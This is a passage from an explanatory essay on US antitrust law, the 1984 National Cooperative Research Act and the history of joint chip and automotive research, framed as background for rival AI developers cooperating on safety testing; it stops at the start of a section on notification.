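# The National Cooperative Research Act and SEMATECH: Antitrust Relief for National Competitiveness, and Its Lessons for Joint AI Safety Testing

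## How US antitrust law treats cooperation between rivals

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 lowered the antitrust risk of joint research by competing companies. SEMATECH, which American chipmakers set up in 1987 with federal money, became the best-known research consortium of that era. Both grew out of a fear that Japan would dominate semiconductors, and both relied on a competitiveness justification, the argument that the law should let rivals cooperate so that their country doesn't fall behind another. In 2025 and 2026, a similar argument entered a dispute over whether rival AI developers need protection from antitrust law when they test models together, share findings about risks or agree to delay. The value of such protection depends on what ordinary antitrust law forbids and how it penalizes violations.

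### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to raise a price or shelve a product does not violate it. Read literally, the section would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restrains someone. When a builder contracts for a year's supply of steel, for example, other suppliers can't make that sale. Courts have therefore long applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court gave a standard account of the two tests judges use to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

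The per se rule covers agreements so plainly harmful to competition that courts don't need to study the industry. Price-fixing is the usual example. If three cement makers agree on a price per ton, a plaintiff has to prove the agreement and little else. They cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, rejected that defense in 1898, and the Supreme Court has refused to allow it ever since.

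Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Court illustrates the rule with an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time within the area the bakery served. Customers lost a possible competitor, but without such a promise few people would pay much for an established business, and fewer would build one up to sell. The judges upheld the promise. Later cases call this kind of promise ancillary, meaning that it is a limited restraint that helps a legitimate transaction work.

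The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) sets out the three steps of a modern rule of reason case. First, the plaintiff must prove a substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then show that the restraint has some benefit for competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit. These steps take time and require evidence about a particular market. The college athletes in *Alston* challenged limits on their compensation in 2014 and 2015 and won in the Supreme Court in 2021.

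Antitrust law normally treats output restrictions like price-fixing. In an output restriction, rivals agree to make, sell or release less than they would if they competed. If cement makers each agree to close a kiln, cement becomes scarce and its price rises, even though they never agreed on a price. There are exceptions where the product could not exist without cooperation. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's caps on televised football games, a restraint that, according to *NCAA v. Alston*, would ordinarily have been illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams must cooperate to stage a season at all, but it still found the caps unlawful.

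Rivals who share a laboratory may produce knowledge that none of them would have paid for alone, and they can still compete over the products they make from it. That plausible benefit to competition is enough to take a joint research agreement out of the per se category. *Rule of Reason Analysis in Intellectual Property Joint Ventures* (Ball, 1991) describes courts in the 1970s and 1980s moving toward the rule of reason for joint ventures wherever such a benefit seemed possible. Joint research can still harm competition, because five firms sharing one laboratory may try fewer ideas than they would in separate ones, and engineers who meet every week can talk about prices. The partners' other agreements are not protected just because they are part of a research venture. For example, a promise to hold finished products off the market is an output restriction, and the partners would have to show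 that the research needs it.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act through civil suits and criminal prosecutions. The U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* makes a violation a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and closely related conduct. The Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, can challenge the same agreements under its own statute against unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Any person or company whose business or property is injured by a violation can also sue, which for a research venture might mean a supplier, a customer or a rival left out of it.

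Companies worry most about private antitrust suits because the damages can be so large. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a successful private plaintiff recovers treble damages (three times the proven harm), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Tripling the damages makes sense against secret cartels, which may never be discovered. If only one cartel in three were caught, and it had to pay only for the harm it did, cartels would still profit on average. This reasoning applies less to joint research that companies conduct openly, because it is easy to detect.

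Liability is also joint and several, meaning that the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one member of the group. The rationale is that the members committed a single wrong together, and the victim should not have to work out each member's share. In most fields of law, a defendant who pays more than its share can recover some of the excess from the others. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal law gives antitrust defendants no such right. When some defendants settle, courts subtract the settlements from the award after trebling it. If the proven harm is $100 million and four of five defendants have settled for $10 million each, the fifth owes $300 million minus $40 million, or $260 million.

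Another hypothetical example shows how this can stop a lawful project. Five firms plan a joint laboratory from which each expects to gain $20 million. Their lawyers think it is legal but see a 5 percent chance that a court will disagree and award $300 million, triple the $100 million of harm it finds. Each firm also expects to spend $6 million on its defense. A firm that fears it will have to pay the whole award faces an expected loss of $15 million, or $21 million with legal costs, and drops out. Limiting the plaintiff to actual damages, known as detrebling, would cut that firm's expected loss to $5 million, or $11 million with legal costs, and it would go ahead.

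The calculation depends on that fear. If the five partners could count on splitting any award evenly, each would expect to pay only $3 million in treble damages, and the laboratory would be worth building. So the deterrent is strongest for the richest partner, which is often the one a research venture most needs. It is also stronger for managers who fear a ruinous loss more than they value an equal chance of gain.

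It is harder to say whether firms really abandoned good projects for this reason. Ball cites a lawyer, Blechman, who argued in 1984 that the cost of litigation alone would keep executives out of research ventures. Ball also cites Starling, a lawyer who suspected in 1989 that the further legislation then before Congress had more to do with business planners' perceptions than with the actual law. The two views are compatible, because executives who overestimate the legal danger can still cancel a project over it. Ball complained that a promise of rule of reason treatment offers limited comfort while nobody can predict what a court will find reasonable.

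### The engineers who argued from safety

The engineers' case of 1978 matters here because the defendants argued that competition itself was dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on bridges, factories and office buildings. Its code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The Justice Department sued in 1972.

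The society admitted the ban and defended it on public safety grounds. It argued that calculating an efficient structure costs more than specifying a crude one, so engineers who had to underbid each other would cut corners, and the lowest bidder would win regardless of skill. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether it should have.

The Court held that it need not. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, reasoned that the safety argument itself confirmed the harm to competition, because the ban could relieve the pressure to cut corners only if it kept fees up. A client who cares about quality is free to ignore price, and an individual engineer is free to refuse to quote one, but the society had made that choice for every client in the market. The society pointed out that Congress itself required federal agencies to pick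 engineers in much the same way. Stevens replied that one buyer's decision not to shop on price does not entitle sellers to impose that choice on all other buyers.

The Court's reasoning applies well beyond engineering. It read the Sherman Act as Congress's judgment that competition improves every element of a bargain, including quality and safety. There may be exceptions, but judges may not look for them. Because cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all kill people, an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In the Court's view, an industry that thinks competition is unsuitable for it should make that argument to Congress.

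NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in the society's magazine, describes this as a per se ruling. The Court called the agreement a restraint "on its face" and found that no elaborate industry analysis was necessary, but it did not quite label the ban per se illegal. The label makes little difference, because the safety defense fails under both the per se rule and the rule of reason. Under either test, a court judges an agreement's effect on competition and may not ask whether competition is a good thing.

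The reasoning is weakest on harm to third parties. A client who hires a cheap engineer may well weigh the risk that the bridge will fall, but the people who drive over it had no part in the bargain, and competition for the client's business gives nobody a direct reason to protect them. Ball, who had worked for years as an engineering consultant, thought the ban had real value and reported that buyers often did choose on cost alone. The Court did not deny that such harm occurs, but it ruled that competitors may not deal with it by private agreement.

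Courts have since followed this approach. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the association argued that its schools served the noncommercial purpose of educating students. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to give it special treatment, quoting the engineers' case to explain that such arguments should be made to Congress.

### What remains open for safety agreements

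The ruling leaves room for more cooperation on safety than its language suggests, because companies compete on safety. Suppose rival ladder makers develop a common strength test and publish the results. Buyers can then tell sound ladders from bad ones, and makers of sound ladders gain sales. A court can count that as a benefit to competition. If the same companies agree that none of them will sell a new ladder until all of them are ready, they are making the engineers' argument that a court should accept less competition for the sake of safety.

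The Court said that ethical rules that "regulate and promote" competition come under the rule of reason, and it left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, it also approved safety-related limits on marketing, provided that they do not harm competition and are reasonably ancillary to protecting the public. It cited *Tripoli v. Wella*, in which a maker of hair products kept its own wholesalers from selling professional preparations to the general public. Because that case involved one company controlling the distribution of its own goods, it is weak support for an agreement among rivals.

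Two further questions are unsettled. The first is whether benefits other than competition can ever count in cases about the professions. Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* that Justice William Rehnquist joined, thought the Court did not need to decide this. The second is whether a benefit in one market can excuse a harm in another. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, the older cases forbid it. In 2021 the Court noted the issue but did not decide it because the athletes had not raised it. A joint venture that raised prices for American buyers while helping American sellers abroad would raise this second question.

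### Four kinds of relief

Companies that want more certainty than this can seek it in four forms, which run from weakest to strongest in the table.

| Relief | Who gives it | What it does | Can a private plaintiff still seek treble damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | Explains in general terms how the agency judges a type of conduct | Yes |
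| Business review letter | Justice Department, on request | States whether the department intends to challenge one proposed arrangement | Yes |
| Statutory safe harbor | Congress | Protects conduct that meets stated conditions from some or all liability | Depends on the statute |
| Exemption | Congress | Takes the conduct outside the antitrust laws altogether | No |

Agencies can issue guidance quickly and withdraw it just as quickly. The two federal agencies published joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. A business review letter is more specific, because the Justice Department writes it in response to a company's description of its own plan, but it covers only the department's intentions on the day it is signed. The department can still sue later, though its stated practice is not to bring criminal charges against a company that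 disclosed everything. Neither guidelines nor a letter binds a state attorney general, a private plaintiff or a judge. Both help most when a company's main worry is a government suit, but the ladder makers are most likely to be sued by a competitor whose product failed the test.

Only Congress can change what a private plaintiff recovers. A safe harbor may reduce recovery modestly, for instance by limiting plaintiffs to actual rather than triple damages when the defendant companies have met certain conditions. The 1984 Act is a safe harbor of this kind. An exemption eliminates recovery for the conduct it covers. By 1978 Congress had granted full or partial exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers, certain newspapers, and the bureaus through which railroads and truckers set rates together.

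Antitrust specialists tend to dislike exemptions. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey about safety agreements between AI companies, opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it when it is no longer useful. But that also makes guidance risky to rely on for a company about to commit ten years of funding to a shared laboratory. Exemptions, on the other hand, can be hard to remove. The Supreme Court in effect exempted professional baseball in 1922, and Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous Supreme Court Subjects College Sports Cartel to Antitrust Scrutiny* quotes the justices in 2021 acknowledging criticism of that decision as "unrealistic" and "aberrational". The Court has declined to extend the exemption to other sports leagues, but baseball still has it.

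## 1969-1984: Japanese chipmakers and the case for relaxing the law

Calls for a research safe harbor grew out of Japanese firms' gains in the market for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Intel introduced the first successful DRAM in 1970, and for several years American firms made nearly all of the world's supply. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms made most of it. In between, the Japanese government had organized a joint research program among the country's largest chipmakers, and many Americans concluded that the program was why Japanese firms had won the market.

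### The VLSI Project

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five rival companies into an association to research very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology of putting a hundred thousand or more transistors on one chip. The companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Japan was opening its computer market to imports, and officials expected IBM to build its next computers around VLSI chips. The project ran for four years and cost a little over 70 billion yen, then roughly $300 million. The government paid about 40 percent, largely through loans that the companies had to repay only if the research made money.

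Only about a fifth of the money went to the shared laboratory, where about 100 researchers from the companies and a government laboratory worked under Yasuo Tarui, a government scientist. Three of the shared laboratory's six sections looked for ways to draw finer patterns on silicon, and the others studied silicon crystals, manufacturing processes and device testing. Each company led one section and the government laboratory led the sixth. The shared laboratory worked on tools and materials that all five firms would need. The firms designed their chips elsewhere, alone or in two smaller groups, and competed to sell them.

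The project produced about 1,000 patent applications and better machines for drawing circuits with electron beams. It also helped Nikon and Canon develop optical machines for printing circuits onto silicon, equipment that Japanese chipmakers had mostly bought from the United States.

Japanese law made such a project easy to arrange. *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (Wright, 1986), a law review comment, describes a 1961 statute that allowed companies to pool money and staff for long-term research. MITI could also approve a research venture and exempt its members from the antimonopoly law.

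Japan's share of the DRAM market rose with each generation of chip. American firms still had about 70 percent of DRAM sales in 1978. By the end of 1979 Japanese firms had about 40 percent of the market for the 16K chip, which stores about 16,000 bits. In the early 1980s they took about 70 percent of the market for its successor, the 64K chip. By 1986 they had at least three-quarters of all DRAM sales, and the American share had fallen to about a fifth.

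The research that Japanese chipmakers pooled from 1976 to 1979 probably improved their equipment and manufacturing, but market shares alone can't show by how much. Americans believed the project was the reason Japan overtook the United States, but the 16K gains came while it was still running, too early for its results to explain much. American chipmakers had cut investment during the recession of 1974-1975 and could not fill their orders when demand returned. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large buyer, reported that Japanese chips failed far less often than American ones. Japanese firms also chose conservative designs for the 64K chip, while some American rivals lost time on more ambitious ones. The Japanese firms belonged to large electronics groups that could keep investing through a slump. American firms also accused them of selling below cost, and the dispute led to a trade agreement in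 1986.

The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara later studied many such projects in *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998). They compared companies by how often each took part in government-sponsored consortia, and measured research output by patents granted in the United States. Frequent participants spent more on research and got more patents from a given amount of spending. Part of the gain seemed to come from spillovers, meaning knowledge from one firm's research that others could use without paying for it.

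Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) covered 145 consortia from 1980 to 1992 and compared participants' patenting in each consortium's field with that of companies outside the consortium. Consortia did best when they concentrated on basic research and when members had a lot to learn from one another. They tended to do worse when members competed closely in product markets, though this result was weaker. Sakakibara had also surveyed research managers at participating companies, who considered the consortia useful but not critical to their competitive position. So the Americans who admired Japanese consortia were right that joint research could raise research output, but these studies do not support the idea that it decided who won a market. Patents are also an imperfect measure of commercial success, since a company can patent more without selling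 more.

### What courts and prosecutors had done

Wright recounts William Baxter's testimony that no court had ever held that joint research and development violated American antitrust laws. The claim carries some weight because Baxter headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and was testifying in favor of changing the law.

Cautious lawyers could still find reasons to worry. The Supreme Court had condemned joint ventures in sweeping language in several older cases, which it had never overruled. In one, from 1951, it held that calling an agreement to suppress competition a joint venture did not excuse it. But the companies in these cases had used their ventures to fix prices, divide markets or pool products, and none of the cases involved a research venture. Merger law posed another possible risk, because the Court had held in 1964 that a joint venture could be unlawful if it removed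 a company that might otherwise have entered the market on its own. The government had never used that theory successfully against a research venture.

The Justice Department tried to reassure companies in 1980 with its *Antitrust Guide Concerning Research Joint Ventures*. The guide advised that the rule of reason applied wherever companies had a legitimate business purpose for doing research jointly. It also noted that partners in a joint project could keep doing their own research, but that competition would suffer if each partner would otherwise have done the same project independently. The advice was sensible, but like all agency guidance, it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

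Of the private cases, *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* worried companies most. Kodak made cameras and film but no flash devices. In 1967 Sylvania offered it the magicube, a flash that needed no battery. Kodak agreed to develop it jointly if Sylvania told no other camera maker about the invention, and later demanded the same secrecy from General Electric for another flash. Berkey, which competed with Kodak in cameras and photofinishing, complained that the secrecy kept rivals from having compatible cameras ready when the new flashes went on sale.

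A jury found for Berkey on these and several other claims, and the trebled damages came to about $80 million. In 1979 a federal appeals court threw out most of that verdict. It applied the rule of reason to the flash agreements but upheld the finding that they were unlawful, and it ordered a new trial on the damages. The court objected to the promise of secrecy that a dominant company had extracted, not to joint development itself. *Berkey* is therefore consistent with Baxter's claim, but only barely. An executive planning a laboratory with competitors might reasonably have worried, because a jury had punished a product development agreement and most research partners want some secrecy.

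### The smog case

In January 1969 the Justice Department brought the government's best-known challenge to joint research, suing General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over air pollution controls. It named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them. Cars then caused about 60 percent of the country's air pollution, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem. The department alleged that since 1953 they had used that cooperation to delay progress.

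The cooperation was based on a cross-licensing agreement of July 1, 1955, which let each automaker use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. The trade association's committees exchanged technical work. According to the 1970 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, the government charged the companies with eliminating competition at every stage, from research to installation, and in buying patents from outside inventors.

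One example in the complaint involved a device that returned crankcase fumes to the engine to be burned. The automakers had allegedly agreed in 1961 not to install it on cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. The complaint also alleged that in 1964 they tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. They equipped the 1966 models with exhaust controls after the state approved devices made by independent suppliers.

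Automakers had a motive to delay together. Pollution controls add to the price of a car but mostly benefit people other than the buyer, so they do little for sales. Regulators are also more likely to require a device once somebody has shown that it works, so the first automaker to succeed might impose a new cost on the whole industry. Under the 1955 agreement, it could not charge the others for its patent. An automaker acting alone might still have moved early for fear that a competitor or supplier would get there first, but an agreement on installation dates would remove that fear.

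The economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig, whom Wright quotes, later wrote that a research venture tends to speed innovation when its members mainly face research competition from outsiders. It may slow innovation when members have more to lose from one another's advances than from all falling behind together. American automakers in the 1950s and 1960s, who faced a cost that none of them wanted, seem to fit the second case well.

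No court decided whether the delay had happened. Before the suit, a grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the companies and the government agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine.

Many public bodies objected, among them Los Angeles County, New York City and four states. Most of those who tried to join the case wanted treble damages. A judgment after trial would have helped them in their own suits, but the Clayton Act withholds that benefit from consent decrees entered before any testimony. They therefore asked the judge to block the settlement or add an admission of liability. He refused, because the companies would not have settled on those terms. But he signed an order that kept the grand jury evidence at the Justice Department, where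 plaintiffs could seek it by subpoena if they showed good cause. The decree took effect in October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed it the following March.

Private and state suits did not settle the facts either. In 1970, fifteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their case directly (State of Washington, *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*), and the Court declined in 1972. In the lower courts, the plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that their suit did not depend on proving any specific delay and involved no conspiracy to keep outside manufacturers from making pollution-control devices. Those concessions narrowed what the plaintiffs had to prove, but they are not evidence that the companies were innocent.

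The decree distinguished research from agreements about when to use it, though that distinction changed over time. It originally barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The Justice Department later agreed not to renew the decree, and a judge approved, but he withdrew his approval in November 1981 because the parties had not followed the legal procedure for changing a decree.

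The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued a looser version in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which explicitly permitted lawful joint research on pollution controls but barred any agreement "to delay installation" or otherwise restrain a company's own choice of dates. Companies could file joint statements with regulators, but they could not agree to withhold individual ones. They had to send the Justice Department copies of certain agreements, such as those restricting publicity about research, covering future patents or having the companies jointly appraise an outsider's patent. Anyone could obtain a royalty-free license to the older patents the companies had shared under the 1955 agreement.

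The judgment also ordered the trade association to give the Environmental Protection Agency technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged under that agreement in the two years before the 1969 decree. The list includes a Ford report on exhaust reactors and a Toyota report on catalytic converters, both from August 1968, along with many papers on measuring emissions, so the committees evidently did real engineering. If the government's account was right, the companies did joint research for years while agreeing to hold back the results, and inspecting the laboratories alone would not have exposed the agreement to withhold them.

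### MCC goes ahead under the old law

American computer and chip companies started a large joint research venture before Congress acted. William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, organized the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982, just after Japan began another government program, this one on advanced computers. MCC was a separate company owned by its members, with Admiral Bobby Inman as president. It was based in Austin, Texas, and worked on computer design, software, chip packaging and tools for designing complex chips.

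The founders took their plans to the Justice Department early. At the end of 1982, the department told them that it did not intend to challenge the company's formation but reserved the right to examine particular research programs. On January 27, 1983, the plaintiffs' lawyer Joseph Alioto wrote to the chairmen of the member companies' boards, threatening a private suit.

A Control Data lawyer told Congress that fear of antitrust liability had made many companies hesitate to join MCC. It nevertheless grew to more than twenty shareholders, including Boeing, Kodak and National Semiconductor. By the time Wright described it, they had committed $600 million and employed 260 scientists. The potential return could outweigh a good deal of legal risk. Control Data expected its $14 million investment to give it access to about $119 million of research over the first three years.

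All but two of the members were among the 500 largest American companies. They could afford lawyers and survive a lawsuit, so their decision to proceed is little evidence of how smaller firms would have acted. Still, section 1 of the Sherman Act had not stopped the country's most prominent research venture, and the companies with the most money to lose had joined it.

### The 1983 hearings

Four congressional committees held hearings on joint research in 1983, according to the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), which lists the bills, reports and hearings behind the law. The Reagan administration sent Congress its own bill that September. Inman and MCC's founders appeared at nearly every hearing on antitrust and joint research.

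Supporters argued that American companies were losing markets because they spent too little on research, and that they would do more research together if they did not fear treble damages. The United States had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. National research spending was 2.6 percent of gross national product in the early 1980s, down from a peak of 2.9 percent in the mid-1960s. Foreign governments seemed more willing to allow joint research. Senator Dennis DeConcini told colleagues that Japanese antitrust law did not prohibit it in computers, lasers or robots. American law did not prohibit it either, but American companies could not get an advance exemption like MITI's.

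Companies also had good economic reasons to share research, though these reasons don't show that antitrust law was what stopped them. Competitors may copy a discovery without paying for it, so each company has an incentive to let others do the work. One survey that Wright cites found that managers gave three-quarters of their laboratories' projects at least an 80 percent chance of success. Private companies apparently avoided riskier projects, and partners could share the risk of a few.

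Antitrust law was only one of several proposed explanations for the decline. Companies' own research spending had grown by 6.6 percent a year from 1976 to 1984, which is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from research. Morron (1985), in *The Administration's Legislation*, lists inflation, taxes and low savings among the explanations offered at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice blamed high real interest rates for discouraging investment and for exchange rates that worsened the trade deficit. Wright replies that American high-technology industries had begun losing ground before the dollar rose in 1980, so the exchange rate can't have been the whole problem.

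D. Bruce Merrifield, an assistant secretary of commerce, stated the fear most strongly. He testified that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive risk treble damages and criminal sanctions on a risky joint research program. But MCC's members were already taking that risk, and prosecutors did not in practice bring criminal cases over openly conducted research. Baxter argued more carefully that there were so few cases that nobody could be sure what a court would do, and that treble damages made any mistaken ruling very expensive. His argument holds even if the law is not hostile, because a small chance of a large award can be enough to stop a lawful project, as with the hypothetical five-firm laboratory.

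There was little evidence that antitrust law had stopped specific projects. J. Paul McGrath, who succeeded Baxter, agreed that legal uncertainty was discouraging ventures, but Justice Department officials could not name one that companies had abandoned because of it. The National Science Foundation's general counsel had identified only 21 pure research ventures formed from 1977 to 1979. Fear of lawsuits could explain why there were so few in such a large economy, but so could a dislike of working with competitors.

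Two law professors doubted that antitrust was the obstacle to joint research. Lawrence Sullivan wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he knew of no evidence that antitrust concerns had deterred economically useful ventures limited to research. Joseph Brodley testified that joint ventures put businesspeople off because they are hard to manage. Partners have to agree on research priorities, the laboratory's location and each partner's contribution before anyone knows what the results will be worth. Some companies do not want to share secrets at all. Monsanto, for example, refused to collaborate with DuPont or Dow on biotechnology. Wright reports that Congress essentially ignored the academic opponents.

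The professors had the better evidence about the law. Courts had not condemned joint research, the Justice Department had published favorable guidance, and MCC had gone ahead. But the fear was also real. Some companies had hesitated over MCC, and Alioto's letter gave them a concrete reason. Nobody established how much research the fear had prevented. A project dropped at the first meeting on a lawyer's advice leaves little record, so the lack of examples does not prove that no projects were lost. Still, the administration wanted the bill and had industry's support, and it would surely have used a good example if it had found one.

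If misplaced fear was the main problem, Congress could address it simply by writing the existing standard into a statute. Senator Joseph Biden described the purpose in roughly those terms, as a signal to companies already prepared to invest. Detrebling went further, because it reduced what an injured plaintiff could recover even from a venture that had broken the law. Some Democrats, including Senator Howard Metzenbaum, worried about weakening private suits. The American Bar Association wanted companies to have the protection without first notifying the government.

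Republican senators tended to see little danger in joint research. Robert Dole wrote in 1984 that such ventures "by definition, pose little anticompetitive risk". At the time, a court order still barred the four largest American automakers from agreeing with one another to delay pollution controls.

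## 1984: what the National Cooperative Research Act changed

President Reagan signed the National Cooperative Research Act on October 11, 1984. It helps companies in three ways. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason. A plaintiff can recover only actual damages, with interest and costs, from a venture that has notified the government. And a plaintiff who brings a baseless suit may have to pay the defendants' legal fees. Some proposals before Congress would have given companies more protection.

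### The bills that Congress passed over

Wright counts ten bills on joint research that the House and Senate Judiciary Committees considered in about eighteen months. The Reagan administration's bill, the National Productivity and Innovation Act, was among the broadest. According to Morron, only one of its four main parts dealt with joint research. The other three would have limited treble damages against companies that license their patents, narrowed the grounds for finding that an owner had misused a patent or copyright, and strengthened patents on manufacturing processes. The Justice Department had treated many patent licensing terms as suspect since the late 1960s, and in 1975 one of its officials listed nine that it considered illegal in themselves. Senator Strom Thurmond, who had introduced the bill in the Senate, proposed in March 1984 to drop all three patent and copyright parts,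 and they were removed in April.

Four House bills would instead have had the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission approve ventures in advance if they met defined standards. This would have given American companies something like the clearance that MITI could give Japanese ones. Critics doubted that anyone could write adequate standards, because a venture could meet every condition and still harm competition, or be useful and fail on a technicality. William Baxter of the Justice Department testified that none of the proposed standards would separate good ventures from bad ones as well as existing law did. The administration also disliked giving agencies a regulatory role in research.

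Wright reports that Congress never seriously considered exempting qualifying ventures from antitrust law, perhaps because it was so hard to devise a formula for choosing them. But advance approval had some support. The U.S. Congress's legislative history includes a separate committee report, dated November 1983, for one of the four bills, H.R. 4043.

Some bills attached conditions requiring a venture to license its technology to outsiders or to admit any firm that wanted to join. Critics argued that companies would invest less if they had to share the results with others who had risked nothing.

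Joseph Creighton, a vice president of the electronics company Harris, wanted to abolish all damages for ventures that disclosed themselves to the government, but few people took up the idea. George Garvey, a law professor who studied treble damages for the House Judiciary Committee, concluded that the remedy worked and that Congress should be careful about changing it.

Detrebling was easier to agree on than any of these. It spared the agencies from judging research plans, left injured plaintiffs with some compensation, and reduced the award that companies said they feared most. Senators Howard Metzenbaum and Robert Dole, who had disagreed about how dangerous joint research was, both praised the final bill as a compromise.

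The House passed its version of the bill 417-0 on May 1, 1984, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*98th Congress > House > Vote 593*), and the Senate passed its own 97-0 on July 31 (*98th Congress > Senate > Vote 580*). A conference committee then settled the differences. The House bill had required companies to disclose how long a venture would last, given the agencies 60 days to publish a notice, and generally awarded legal fees to whichever side won. The committee dropped the disclosure requirement on duration, cut the 60 days to 30, and made it much harder for winning defendants to collect fees. The Senate approved the result on September 26 and the House on October 1.

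### What counts as a research venture

The U.S. Congress defined a "joint research and development venture" as a group of activities that two or more parties undertake for any of these purposes:

- theoretical analysis, experiments or the systematic study of phenomena
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning scientific findings into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, which includes making and testing prototypes
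- collecting, exchanging and analyzing research information

Suppose five battery makers want to know why a promising material wears out. Under the Act, they could study the chemistry together, develop a test for wear and build a few trial cells. They may build a shared facility, keep the work secret, and patent and license what they discover. They could also keep separate laboratories and just compare their data, because exchanging research information is enough to qualify. That rule later became relevant to AI companies that want to compare safety tests.

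The Act's definition of a joint research and development venture covers basic research, prototypes and experimental production. The conference committee's report set the limit at joint activity whose sole purpose is to prepare a product for the market. Wright is therefore too narrow in stating that ventures must limit themselves to basic research to keep the Act's benefits.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first rules out exchanges of information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the research reasonably requires them. The battery makers might need to know what each pays for cobalt to decide which materials are worth studying, but they would not need one another's price lists.

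The second exclusion covers any agreement that restricts, requires or otherwise involves a member's production or marketing of a product. It exempts patents, trade secrets and similar information that the venture develops, but not restrictions that the research needs. If the battery makers agree not to sell cells with the new material before a set date, the Act does not protect that agreement, whatever their reason for making it. The Act does not protect a joint factory either.

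The third exclusion protects each member's independence. Partners may not use the venture to control inventions made elsewhere, or to require or forbid members' other research, except as reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets or results. The battery makers could bar a member from taking their shared data to a competing project, but they could not make it close its own laboratory.

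Ordinary antitrust law applies to conduct that falls under one of the Act's exclusions. The conduct does not get the Act's benefits, but the exclusion does not make it illegal. A court might still use the rule of reason for a limited restraint that made the research possible, as courts did before 1984.

### How courts were to judge a venture

The Act forbids courts to apply the per se rule to conduct within the definition, under either federal antitrust law or similar state laws. Courts must instead judge whether the conduct is reasonable, taking into account "all relevant factors affecting competition", including competition in research itself, which the Act treats as a separate market. Companies get this treatment whether or not they notify the government.

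Courts had little experience with the fairly new idea of a research market. The conference report, which Wright describes at length, told them to count every firm, foreign or domestic, with the ability and incentive to do comparable research, even if it sold nothing that competed with the members' products. Five battery makers with most of the American market might therefore have only a modest share of the world's battery research.

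This gave the competitiveness justification a limited legal role. A strong Japanese laboratory counts in a venture's favor because the American partners would find it harder to slow research without falling behind. A plaintiff can answer this argument about competition with evidence that the foreign laboratory is weak or is working on something else. The Act does not let a court excuse a harmful venture on the ground that it is good for the country, and it does not mention public safety. Wright notes that one commentator questioned whether courts could consider benefits unrelated to competition, and cites the 1978 engineers' case as a reason for doubt.

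The conference report identified four dangers. A venture with too many members might leave too few independent efforts, so that one mistaken choice of method would set back the whole field. The members might shut out competitors who could not do the research on their own. They might agree to slow innovation or hold back its results. Wright warns that such collusion is hard to detect and that consumers may not feel its effects for years. Cooperation on research might also lead to cooperation on prices and output.

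Congress set no maximum size for a research venture. Baxter had testified that a venture with 15 to 20 percent of the relevant research was unlikely to do harm, and the conference report expressed little concern about ventures that left room for four or five others of equal size. It also allowed for a venture that included an entire industry, if the research could not be done efficiently on a smaller scale. In such a case, the antitrust violation might be leaving a competitor out. Baxter gave the example of a project that needs 51 percent of an industry to be efficient. The other 49 percent could not form an efficient venture of their own, so the partners might have to let them in.

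### The notice

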